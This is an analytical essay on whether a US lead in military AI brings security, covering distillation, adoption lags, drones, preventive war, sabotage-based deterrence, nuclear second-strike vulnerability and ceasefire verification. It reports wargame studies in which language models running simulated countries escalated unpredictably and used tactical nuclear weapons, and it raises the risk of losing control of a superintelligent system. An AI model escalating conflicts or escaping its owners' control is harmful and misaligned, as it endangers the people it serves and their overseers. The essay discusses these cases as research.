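In *distillation*, a laboratory sends a large number of questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker one, the student, to reproduce its answers and reasoning. The laboratory only needs to be able to query the teacher, so it can copy a closed model. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, gives the example of Stanford researchers who spent $600 in 2023 using distillation to teach a version of Meta's Llama to follow instructions. That was on top of the $82,000 it had cost to train Llama itself. Distillation makes catching up cheaper, but a laboratory still needs a good model to start from and chips to run it.

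Elbaum concludes that export controls on chips are not enough to keep a lead, because of distillation. He wants the Pentagon to place liaison officers inside AI companies and to arrange exclusive access to important new models for a period before their public release. Exclusive access would help because nobody can distil a model they can't query. However, the companies would lose sales, and the Pentagon would benefit only if it could use the model before the period ended.

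Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories are short of computing power and have stayed close because weak enforcement lets them exploit gaps in the export rules and distill American models on a large scale. If the United States and its allies stopped both, Anthropic thinks they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company would benefit from such a crackdown because it sells some of the models that rivals copy. By the rule above, ending distillation would bring the lead only to about 13 months, so a 24-month lead would require a much greater advantage in chips or faster progress at American laboratories.

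China's shortage is only partly due to export controls. Chan told Congress in April that limited capital was also a cause. The Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but no chips had arrived when The Cipher Brief reported on the sales, because Beijing was steering buyers towards domestic suppliers. China is therefore giving up some computing power now to depend less on America later. Strict enforcement of export controls could delay its independence in chips until the late 2030s, according to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*.

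### The lead in adoption

The Cipher Brief argues that a small lead in AI models is "effectively meaningless" in military terms because armed forces take years to absorb what laboratories make in months. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that most military AI programmes get stuck between a prototype and trusted use. They need clean data, secure systems, clear lines of authority and connections to equipment not designed for AI.

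Slow adoption does not by itself cancel a lead. If both armies take three years to put a new model to use, the side that has the model seven months earlier still fields it seven months earlier. What matters is the difference between the delays. Let *m* be a country's lead in the laboratory, *d* the months its own forces need to adopt a model and *e* the months its rival's forces need. Its lead in the field is then

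*m* + *e* − *d*

If American laboratories lead by seven months, but the United States takes 36 months to adopt a new model and China takes 24, China would be five months ahead in adoption (7 + 24 − 36 = −5). These adoption times are invented, but two bureaucracies that each take years could easily differ by more than seven months. The Cipher Brief is therefore right that adoption probably matters more than the lead in models.

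The United States has had trouble turning its best models into military tools. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon provides access only through the cloud, so troops can't build its models into weapons or sensors. An enemy would also try to cut the connection, and in March the Army began a project to make AI work without it. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified networks, but it refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

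GenAI.mil has spread much faster, to as many as two million users a week. A clerk drafting a letter and an analyst sorting intercepted messages each count as one user. The total doesn't show whether the tool helped either do the job better, or whether a unit could still use it after an enemy cut its connection. It also can't show a lead over China, because there is no comparable Chinese figure.

According to The Cipher Brief, China could put its technology companies to work for its armed forces almost at once. That claim describes the government's power to give companies orders more than its ability to make what they produce work in combat. Qian warns that observers often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements.

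### The lead in drones

At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed drones designed to fly into battle beside fighter jets. Three American defence and intelligence officials told Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, in *US, China race to build AI weapons*, that Pentagon officials had concluded their programme for uncrewed combat aircraft was behind China's. Pentagon officials also thought Russia was ahead in building factories for advanced drones. In March 2026 the American company Anduril began making similar aircraft in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule.

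A parade shows that a country has some aircraft, but not how many it can build or how well they fly without a pilot. The officials presumably had better evidence than the parade, but their department was also asking Congress for over $13 billion for autonomous systems, and such money is easier to get if the country is behind. Frenkel and colleagues found it unclear which country was furthest ahead overall, since budgets are secret and many programmes are still experimental.

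If China leads in making drones, that lead may last longer than an American lead in AI models. A rival can copy some of a model's abilities by querying it over the internet, but has no similar way to copy a factory, its suppliers and its trained workers. China also installs more industrial robots than any other country. The United States could buy more drones quickly and still take years to match China's manufacturing capacity.

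### Could a lead of months be decisive?

The strongest reply is that a lead of months could matter much more once AI can do AI research. Suppose an American laboratory is six months ahead when its models become able to replace its researchers, and its research then goes ten times as fast. By the time a Chinese laboratory reaches the same point, the American one has made as much progress as would once have taken five years, which is longer than the time from ChatGPT's release to November 2026. The leader might use its advantage to design new weapons, find flaws in its rival's networks and plan how to use both.

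Some of the limits on the American lead would also weaken. A laboratory could keep such a model for its own research, where rivals couldn't distill it. Computing power would matter more, because automated researchers run on chips, and a country with 16 times as many chips could run about 16 times as many researchers. Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project expects America to win if the acceleration comes in 2027 or 2028. The group accepts that China would be in a strong position if it comes in the 2030s.

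AI already helps to train new models, as Anthropic points out, but it may speed up research only slightly. A tenfold acceleration should appear in the models' scores. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's models gained about 10 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o3 in April 2025, and about 12 in the year between o3 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which is far less than a tenfold increase. If American laboratories were pulling away, the gap with China should also be growing quickly, but the estimates show no such trend. This evidence is a weak guide to the future, because the scores stop in spring 2026 and a laboratory could begin such an acceleration with an unreleased model.

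Chips may limit the acceleration as well. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told TIME that computing power is arguably the biggest single driver of progress. An AI that thinks of experiments ten times as fast still has to wait for computers to run them. If a laboratory spends half its research time waiting for those runs, even instant thinking would only double its speed, and a six-month lead would equal a year of ordinary progress.

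A better design also has to be turned into a weapon. An AI might design a superior drone in an afternoon, but six months is a short time to make its motors and explosives, test it under jamming and train crews to use it. Supporters of the case for superiority can reply that advanced AI would also speed up factories, and that cyber weapons don't need factories. AISI found that two closed models released in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, so a lead of months is most likely to matter in cyber operations.

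Even a large American lead would be decisive against China only if it let the United States prevent nuclear retaliation. A president would need to be almost certain of that before relying on it, because a few surviving missiles could destroy several cities. China's leaders might also act before the lead grew that large. A lead could therefore be very useful in espionage or a limited war but still fall well short of what the United States would need to overwhelm a peer.

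The possibility of acceleration makes it hard to say how large a lead is enough. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead, and should keep their lead as large as possible. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. Without one, a government can always find a reason to delay using its lead to slow down or to bargain.

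## How would a rival respond to falling behind?

If the United States built a large AI lead, China's leaders might become more cautious. They might also build faster, or attack before the lead grew any larger. The security case for superiority assumes that they would choose caution.

### The deterrence model and the spiral model

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, contrasted two ways in which states misjudge each other in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout for students, compares them. In the *deterrence model*, a state makes the mistake of giving way to satisfy its rival, which concludes that threats work and demands more. When the first state finally stands firm, the rival doesn't believe it and goes too far. In the *spiral model*, a state makes the mistake of threatening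 its rival. It builds up its arms or punishes the rival to make it behave better, but the rival becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The first state then decides that it was too mild. This cycle can lead to war even between countries with only minor differences.

The models imply opposite policies, and "peace through strength" depends on the deterrence model. According to the handout, firmness works best against a state that wants more than it admits and knows that it does. Concessions are most dangerous when the rival is strong, its claims are illegitimate and the concession makes it stronger. China's claim to Taiwan meets some of these conditions, since China is strong and the island's ports and chip factories would make it stronger. But China's leaders consider the claim legitimate, and according to the handout, firmness is riskier against a state that believes it is in the right.

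Governments are slow to notice they are in a spiral. They underestimate how aggressive their own conduct looks, and they assume the other side knows they mean no harm. An American official who thinks drones on Taiwan are obviously defensive will then see China's reaction as malice. But a spiral doesn't always require misjudgement. Van Evera notes in *Three Types of Spirals* that a state caught in the security dilemma may know that its measures threaten others and take them anyway.

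A Chinese build-up alone would not show which model fits, because an ambitious state that meets resistance buys more weapons in the hope of still winning, and a frightened state buys them for fear of losing. The types of weapons China bought would be more informative. Landing ships would suggest ambition, while better-hidden missiles would suggest fear. The best evidence would be China's response to American restraint, since China would relax under the spiral model and push harder under the deterrence model, though few governments would run that experiment on purpose. Records of what leaders said in private would also help, but historians usually get them decades too late.

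A state that only wants safety could try to prove it. Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that it can do so without endangering itself only when defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones and neither kind has the advantage. AI makes the first condition hard to meet. The same software can guide a drone to an invader's landing ship or to a ship in its home port, and a foreign observer can't see which target it will be given.

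### The parade in Beijing

The military parade of September 2025 is a small test of the two models with the roles reversed, because China displayed its strength and the United States felt it was falling behind. Frenkel and colleagues report that the drones on show immediately alarmed American officials, who pushed defence companies to do more. The officials did not become more cautious, and when Anduril began making similar aircraft three months early, a defence official described this as part of an effort to close the gap.

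The parade probably had a modest effect. Anduril had announced its Ohio factory in January 2025, eight months earlier, so the parade can account for at most three months of acceleration. Even a small acceleration is awkward for the security case, however. The officials followed the deterrence model, fearing that weakness would invite trouble. If Chinese officials reason the same way about American factories, which their intelligence services watch, the two governments will create an arms spiral while each believes it is practising deterrence. Palmer Luckey told the reporters that Russia, China and the United States were all building AI weapons as a deterrent.

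Those who expect an American display of strength to calm Beijing have to explain why a Chinese one alarmed Washington. They can answer that the United States wants nothing China already has. That may be true, but a Chinese planner would be reckless to rely on it.

### Preventive war

Two governments could understand each other perfectly and still fight a preventive war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight, since war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers is that a state may be unable to commit itself to a bargain. If a rising state could make a binding promise never to exploit its future strength, its rival would have no reason to attack today. But nobody can enforce that promise, so the rival may attack before the state is strong enough to demand more.

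Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100 in each of five periods. If they go to war, each side loses 40 and the winner keeps everything from then on. One state has a 50 percent chance of winning now, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 500 − 40 = 210 to it.

After the first period, the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 20 percent. A war over the four remaining periods would then be worth only 0.2 × 400 − 40 = 40 to it, so the stronger rival could keep the peace by offering only 40. Even if the rival gave up the whole 100 in the first period, peace would bring the declining state at most 100 + 40 = 140, so it does better to fight now. If its chance fell only to 45 percent, a later war would be worth 0.45 × 400 − 40 = 140 and peace would bring up to 240, so it would do better to accept a peaceful deal. In this example, the declining state does better to fight now if its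 chance will fall below 37.5 percent.

These sums assume that the rival takes all it can once it is stronger. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, considers the most that such a rival could credibly promise. If the declining state has a 20 percent chance of winning a later war, that war would be worth 0.8 × 400 − 40 = 280 to the rival, so the rival would be willing to hand over up to 400 − 280 = 120 to avoid it. Peace would then bring the declining state 220, slightly more than war.

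| Chance of winning after the first period | Value of fighting now | Value of peace with the least generous rival | Value of peace with the most generous rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 210 | 240 | 320 |
| 20% | 210 | 140 | 220 |
| 15% | 210 | 120 | 200 |

In the last row, the shift is so large that no promise the rival would keep can prevent the war. Powell gives a general condition for states that care enough about the future. If Δ is the fall in the declining state's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of the prize that war would destroy, the declining state fights when

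Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*

A fall of about 11 percentage points is enough if war would destroy a tenth of the prize, but no fall is large enough if war would destroy half or more, because the fall, Δ, cannot exceed 1. A nuclear war between the United States and China would surely destroy more than half of anything they might fight over, so the condition supports advocates of superiority in the case of all-out war.

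The declining state in this theory fears the peace it will later have to accept, rather than a later invasion. German leaders in 1914 worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary, and Russia could not credibly promise to hold back. Fearon doubts that this alone caused the war. The Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way over Serbia, and their fear of its growth made them more willing to take the risk. He also points out that a rising state can have a selfish reason to limit its own strength, since this may save it from attack. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains.

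### When would AI cause such a shift?

Most military AI would change the odds too slowly to justify a preventive war. If better targeting software cut China's chance of winning by five percentage points, for example, China would still be in the first row of the table. The risk of preventive war is greater if Chinese leaders come to believe that American AI is about to automate its own development and pull far ahead.

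They would not have to be certain of it. Suppose they expect a fall to 20 percent with probability *q*, and a fall to 45 percent otherwise. With the least generous rival, peace would be worth 240 − 100*q*, so war would be worth more than peace once *q* rose above 30 percent. A state that exaggerates its AI to impress a rival might therefore provoke the attack it hoped to deter. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops it.

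The damage from war is still fairly low in the example. A state that wanted to stop a rival's AI without risking its own cities would look for a form of attack short of war.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of attacks on AI projects could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang used to run a data company. The paper calls the idea *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War. It is a form of deterrence by denial, in which a state that tries to dominate the world through AI must expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished.

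A rival would begin with espionage, such as reading an AI company's internal messages. It would then turn to covert sabotage, using hackers or bribed insiders to spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

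Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the major powers are already in this position, because attacking an AI project is much easier than protecting one. A state could bury its data centres, but they estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. The site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. In their view, deterrence depends on a shared understanding of the danger and does not require a treaty.

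They do think governments have to maintain the arrangement. Each side should say in advance which steps it might take, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war. Data centres should be far from cities. States should also agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. States could then use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would spare data centres that only run ordinary services.

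MAIM is compatible with strong armed forces. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed it, recommends that the United States buy AI-enabled weapons and make its own drones and advanced chips. But the paper opposes a "strategic monopoly" that would leave every other state at one country's mercy. It therefore opposes a government crash programme to build superintelligence, like the one that a US congressional commission recommended in 2024. Rivals could see the desert compound that would house such a programme from space, and the paper predicts that China would not wait for the programme to succeed. It also rejects a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities that a moratorium would prohibit.

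The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in several ways. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a state may not know how close its rival is to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold wrote in 2025 that the proposal has an "observability problem". If China couldn't tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one, it might attack too early or too late. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, made a similar case the same year in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*. Spies would also have the least time to report progress when it was fastest and the danger was greatest.

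Sabotage may only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues offer as a precedent, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and Iran replaced them. A company can also keep copies of a model in several places. The threat of an attack that would cause a crisis and delay a project by six months is a much weaker deterrent than the certain loss of a capital city. Under nuclear deterrence, both sides are also better off doing nothing, while MAIM requires somebody to attack first, in peacetime, on uncertain evidence.

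The proposal is more convincing as a warning than as a plan for stability. A state falling behind might try sabotage even if it worked only half the time, because covert attacks are cheap and deniable. The United States has more data centres to lose, and a larger lead would give China more reason to attack them.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. Advocates of a race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed enemy, and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument. They conclude that if Chinese leaders know an American project would leave China unable to defend itself, they have strong reason to stop it, by force if necessary.

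They think the project could escape this danger in only three cases. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to race. The project might stay secret, which is hard for something that uses so much electricity and so many scarce engineers. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be very close and nobody would have time to spare for safety. Better security doesn't help, because if spies can get in, China keeps up by stealing the research, and if they can't, it has more reason to attack.

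The same assumptions make success dangerous. A machine that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's army if people lost control of it. It would have to improve very fast to become decisive before anyone could respond, leaving engineers little time to learn how to control it. Even a controllable system would give the few people in charge of it overwhelming power over their fellow citizens, which could threaten the democracy it was meant to protect from China.

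Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments face a *trust dilemma*, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If the rival holds back with probability *q*, holding back has an expected payoff of 10*q* and racing has an expected payoff of 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so a state should hold back whenever *q* is above 1/9.

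That result is encouraging, but it depends on the payoff for racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Someone who thinks that superintelligence is controllable and that victory would be glorious will choose a number that high. Katzke and Futerman themselves write that a United States government concerned with its own survival would race if it saw a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system but a 20 percent chance that China would build one if it didn't.

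Their argument is also limited, as they acknowledge, to a race to superintelligence, and it leaves room for the United States to seek a general technological advantage. Most of the case for AI superiority concerns drones, sensors and planning software, which would not disarm a nuclear power. An advocate can therefore avoid the trap by giving up the claim that AI would settle the rivalry for good. Karp's hope for exclusive control of the most advanced battlefield AI comes close to the trap, while Colby's strategy of denial is far from it.

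### Submarines and mobile missiles

The most dangerous loss for a rival would be its second-strike capability. China and Russia both hide some of their nuclear missiles in submarines and on trucks. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by making the ocean "transparent" or by pinpointing every mobile launcher. Missile defences that could stop any missiles that survived a first strike would have a similar effect.

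Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that this vulnerability was growing before the recent advances in AI. States protect their missiles by hardening or hiding them. More accurate weapons had made hardening less effective, and better sensors and faster data processing were making hiding less effective too. Lieber and Press concluded that arsenals were becoming easier to destroy and that deep cuts in the number of warheads would make the problem worse. AI strengthens their case because it can search the many satellite images and sonar recordings that analysts don't have time to examine.

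Sceptics reply that AI can also help forces hide, as Edward Geist of RAND argued in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). A mobile launcher can hide among inflatable decoys, and a crew that learns when satellites pass overhead can move between passes. At sea, sound fades and bends, and software cannot recover a signal that never reached the microphone. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), also expect nuclear deterrence to survive, because an attacker would need near-perfect results against every part of the enemy's force and could not test the whole plan beforehand.

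A simple calculation supports the sceptics. Suppose a state has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent, and on average two or three launchers would survive. With a 99 percent chance for each launcher, the chance of destroying them all is only about 61 percent. It reaches 95 percent only when the chance for each launcher is 99.9 percent. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because one clever decoy might fool the software everywhere at once. That makes the outcome less predictable and gives the attacker another reason for doubt.

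But Lieber and Press may be right about trends even if an actual attack would be foolish. Governments plan for the worst case, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani warn that the fear of losing a deterrent could be dangerous even if the deterrent is sound. A state that doubts its missiles would survive might build more of them, or prepare to launch them as soon as its radars indicate an attack. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) makes the same point about drone swarms that could attack missile submarines, antennas and command posts. An attacker might have little confidence in such a strike, but the possibility of one would still make nuclear rivals more nervous and distrustful.

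The ability to find a rival's missile launchers is the clearest case in which a lead could make the leader less safe. The United States gains little from being able to find 90 percent of China's launchers, since China could still retaliate with the rest. If China responds by preparing to launch its missiles more quickly, a false alarm becomes more dangerous for both countries.

### Escalation at machine speed

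Altmann and Sauer are most worried about accidents. They describe a crisis in which two countries have deployed swarms of autonomous weapons close to each other. Because the faster swarm wins, each side has programmed its swarm to react within a fraction of a second. A sensor misreads a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame. One swarm dodges or fires, the other responds, and the fighting spreads before any officer knows it has begun. Neither country can test in advance how the swarms would interact, because neither has access to the other's software.

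They compare it with the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which high-speed trading programs helped send American share prices plunging within minutes. Automatic circuit breakers stopped the fall. A stock exchange can pause all trading, but nobody has that authority over two armies. In the Cold War, early-warning systems repeatedly reported attacks that weren't happening, once because somebody had loaded a training tape. People had between 10 minutes and several hours to check, and they found the mistake each time.

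The argument rests on analogies, and Altmann and Sauer made it before any country had large autonomous swarms. Armies also have reason to be cautious, since a malfunctioning swarm may attack its owner's troops. Altmann and Sauer accept that the mechanism applies only when both sides have these weapons, which an advocate of superiority could cite as a reason to be far ahead. But officials told Frenkel and colleagues that China is developing systems that let dozens of drones coordinate attacks without human input.

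A state that is behind might also try to compensate by removing people from its decisions. In 2016 Robert Work, the Pentagon's second-ranking official, said that the United States would not let machines decide to kill except where events moved faster than human reactions, as in cyber warfare. According to *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (Sauer, 2016), he added that the country might face "a competitor who is more willing to delegate authority to machines" and would then have to decide how to compete. If China delegated that authority because it was behind, an American lead would have made a fast, accidental war more likely.

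In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of invented countries. In each simulation, eight countries run by the same model dealt with one another for 14 simulated days, and each day every country chose from a list of actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up their arms. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

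In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, and no model surrendered.

These results are a good reason not to let a chatbot manage a crisis, but they are weak evidence of how China would respond to falling behind. The studies ran few games, and the models may treat the exercise as fiction, in which crises usually get worse. Companies have since replaced most of these models. A government would also consult advisers and generals and consider its own survival. The studies would become more relevant if commanders under time pressure began to accept a model's recommendations without checking them.

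### The replies from advocates of superiority

Advocates can point out that states very rarely launch preventive attacks on nuclear powers. American officials considered striking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, and decided against it. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but none of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. By this reasoning, China would not bomb a data centre in Texas, because it could not be sure that the United States would respond only in kind.

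Past cases suggest that a rival falling behind is unlikely to start an open war, but they offer much less reassurance about sabotage. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons to Ukraine's drone raid on its bomber bases, even though the bombers were part of its nuclear deterrent and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. No nuclear power has yet faced the sudden loss of its ability to retaliate, so there is no precedent for how one would behave if AI threatened to cause it.

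They also reply that a rival may arm no matter what the other side does. In 2017, years before Hegseth's memorandum, China's government set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Stalin began his atomic programme during the Second World War, before the United States had tested a bomb. If China is going to build military AI anyway, American restraint would leave the United States weaker without making anyone safer.

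This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that China would stop if the United States did. But it does not refute the spiral model, which requires only that a rival build more weapons, or more dangerous ones, than it otherwise would. Stalin, for example, turned a small atomic programme into a crash programme after Hiroshima. Statistics on arms races also provide no evidence that rivals who arm against each other fight fewer wars.

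China's response may depend more on what the United States builds than on how far ahead it gets. Drones that can sink an invasion fleet threaten something China may want to do, while software that tracks its missile submarines threatens its survival. The United States could buy the drones and forgo the software, but some underwater sensors would be useful for both, and Chinese admirals would have to guess what the Americans were using them for.

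## Why might a technological ceasefire make war more likely?

Many strategists believe that halting the race for an AI lead would be more dangerous than continuing it, even if racing could frighten China into arming faster or attacking sooner. Some of their arguments concern a mutual ceasefire, and others concern unilateral restraint. Critics often merge the two, but a ceasefire fails when a partner cheats, while rivals can openly overtake a state that stops alone.

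### Schelling's nervous world

The central argument comes from Thomas Schelling, an economist who won a Nobel prize for his work on conflict and helped to found modern arms control. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), he and Morton Halperin treated weapons themselves as a main cause of war. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) quotes their view that the superpowers were "to some extent trapped by our military technology". When bombers are exposed to a surprise attack, for instance, the remedy is to protect them, not necessarily to have fewer of them. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960), Schelling had already described a kind of arms control that takes deterrence as given and tries to improve it.

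Total disarmament would take away the weapons that deterrence depends on. Schelling examined that problem in a 1962 article, "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament", and returned to it after President Obama committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, asked why such a world should be safer than one with a few of them. Governments would still know how to build the bomb. He wrote that Switzerland doesn't really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided to today. The important question is how many weapons each government could produce, and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first two bombs, but India, which has already made some, might need only a few weeks.

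A government could also hide weapons or the material to make them. Schelling pointed out that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer of his refrigerator. A hidden stock matters more when other states have fewer weapons. If two states may each keep 1,000 warheads, one that hides another 20 has 2 percent more than its rival, which makes little difference. The same 20 would give it twice as many as its rival if each were allowed 20, and would make it the only one with nuclear weapons if both had agreed to keep none.

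In a crisis, each government would have to assume that the others were about to rebuild, so it would start rebuilding too. The first to finish could bomb the enemy's laboratories, demand surrender and call this self-defence, since the enemy might be days away from doing the same. Schelling expected a dozen or so countries to keep teams drilled for such a crisis, with targets already chosen.

He also saw that readiness to rearm might keep the peace. If every government made it known that it would immediately match any rearmament, a government that cheated would gain less. He imagined a "rearmament agreement" under which all sides would quickly build small deterrent forces while the disarmament inspectors watched, though he gave it only a slim chance.

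Within months, Alex Bollfrass (2009), then at the Stimson Center, an American think tank, replied in *Freezer Burn, Part II* that Schelling overrated a handful of bombs. He argued that nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, but that this doesn't win wars. The American Civil War, for instance, went on after Atlanta burned and Richmond fell, and ended only when the Confederate armies faced certain defeat. He added that a government would weigh the consequences before rearming, and that the great powers would have disarmed only after their relations had improved and they had agreed on a swift conventional response to violations.

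That last point is a fair answer about nuclear abolition, which nobody expects soon. It helps advocates of an AI pause less, because they want one now, while Washington and Beijing still distrust each other. Bollfrass's doubt about a handful of bombs applies better to AI, because a state that secretly trained a superior model would still have to defeat an opponent's armed forces with it.

Schelling objected to having no weapons at all, but he thought drastic cuts made sense. The alternative models in *Arms Races and War Initiation* support this distinction. If safety depends on being able to punish an attacker, near-complete disarmament is hazardous, but mutual cuts to moderate levels do not make war more likely and may make it less likely. A freeze on military AI would leave both countries with their missiles, ships and existing drones, so it would be much less dangerous than the total disarmament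 Schelling described. The exception is a ban on a capability that neither side has yet, such as superintelligence. Both countries would start from zero, and if the first to build it could disarm the other, any serious crisis would be a reason to start building.

Gavin doubts that weapons are a main cause of war. In July 1961 President Kennedy read a memo from Schelling advising that any nuclear weapons used in a conflict over Berlin should be used to frighten the Soviets rather than to win the battle. Gavin finds little in the memo that was stabilizing, and he thinks Schelling had too simple a view of past arms races. The dispute in 1961 was over the status of West Berlin, and changing the design of bombers would not have settled it. If such disputes matter more than weapons do, a ceasefire is less likely either to cause or to prevent a war than Schelling's reasoning suggests.

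### Restarting AI after a halt

A halt in AI development would leave more in place than nuclear disarmament would. Engineers can take a warhead apart and put its plutonium under guard. A pause in training advanced models would leave the chips in their data centres, where they would keep running existing models for customers. The training data, the engineers' skills and the last finished models would survive too. To know how strong a country was in AI during a pause, a rival would therefore need the equivalent of Schelling's timetable, showing which models the country could build and how many months each would take once it decided to build them.

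A pause on training could also become easier to break the longer it lasted, because laboratories would keep buying chips for ordinary business. If a laboratory needed 12 months to train a forbidden model when the agreement began, and doubled its stock of chips every year, it would need six months after one year and three months after two, assuming chips were the only constraint. Supporters of a pause could propose limiting chips as well as training, but that would also burden hospitals, banks and everyone else who uses them.

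They can also point out that armed forces take much longer to integrate a model than laboratories take to train one. A restart would therefore usually take longer than these figures to produce a military advantage, except perhaps in cyber operations, which don't require manufacturing.

A freeze on fielding weapons could be easier to reverse than a freeze on training models. If two armies agreed to keep autonomous targeting software out of their drones, either could install it overnight. In his 2009 essay, Schelling wrote that strategists wanted preparations in a crisis to be invisible, to avoid alarming the enemy, but also visible enough that the enemy could tell when nobody was making them. Outsiders can't see a software update, so a worried commander would have to assume that the other side had already installed one. Schelling also warned against storing nuclear warheads far from their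 missiles, because an attacker could then disable the force by hitting the storage site, the missiles or the road between them. An army that kept its drones' forbidden components in one depot would have the same weakness.

### When cheating pays

Let *G* be what a state gains if it breaks out of a ceasefire undetected, *L* what it loses if the others catch it, and *d* the chance that they do. Count keeping the agreement as zero. Cheating is then worth (1 − *d*)*G* − *dL* on average, and it does not pay as long as

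*d* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If *G* is 100 and *L* is 50, the chance of detection has to be above 100/150, or about 67 percent. If *G* rises to 900 and *L* stays at 50, the chance has to be above 900/950, or about 95 percent. The parties could instead raise the penalty. Increasing *L* to 450 would bring the required chance back to about 67 percent, but a penalty that large would have to frighten a great power, and the other parties would have to be willing to impose it.

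Detection must also come early enough for the other parties to complete their response before the cheat breaks out. If noticing a violation takes four months and responding takes six, the agreement holds against a breakout that takes 12 months but fails against one that takes eight, because the cheat gains its advantage two months before the response is complete.

The two conditions work together, because detection does not deter cheating if it comes too late for a response. Suppose that inspectors have a 20 percent chance each month of noticing a violation, and that a response takes six months. If a breakout takes 12 months, inspectors have six months to notice it, and their chance of doing so is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74 percent. That is enough to deter cheating when the gain is 100. If the breakout takes eight months, they have only two months and a 36 percent chance, which is too low to deter it.

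If one country breaks the ceasefire, the most natural response is for the other to restart its own programme, which Schelling thought might deter cheating. But two countries with similar laboratories need about the same time to restart, so the honest one will finish later by however long it took to notice the breach. If that took four months and a four-month lead is decisive, restarting would be too late. The honest country would need a faster response, such as sabotaging the cheat's data centres, and the ceasefire would end in the kind of attack it was meant to avoid.

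Inspectors who treat every unusual electricity bill as a violation will catch more cheats, but they will also accuse more governments that have done nothing wrong. If the agreed response to a violation is to restart the arms race, a false alarm could end the ceasefire even though no one cheated.

All these numbers are invented, and a real government would not know its own *G*, let alone its rival's. The formula also leaves out reputation and domestic politics, unless *L* includes them. But it shows why two people who agree on how good the inspectors are can still disagree on whether they are good enough.

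### A freeze that keeps a bad balance

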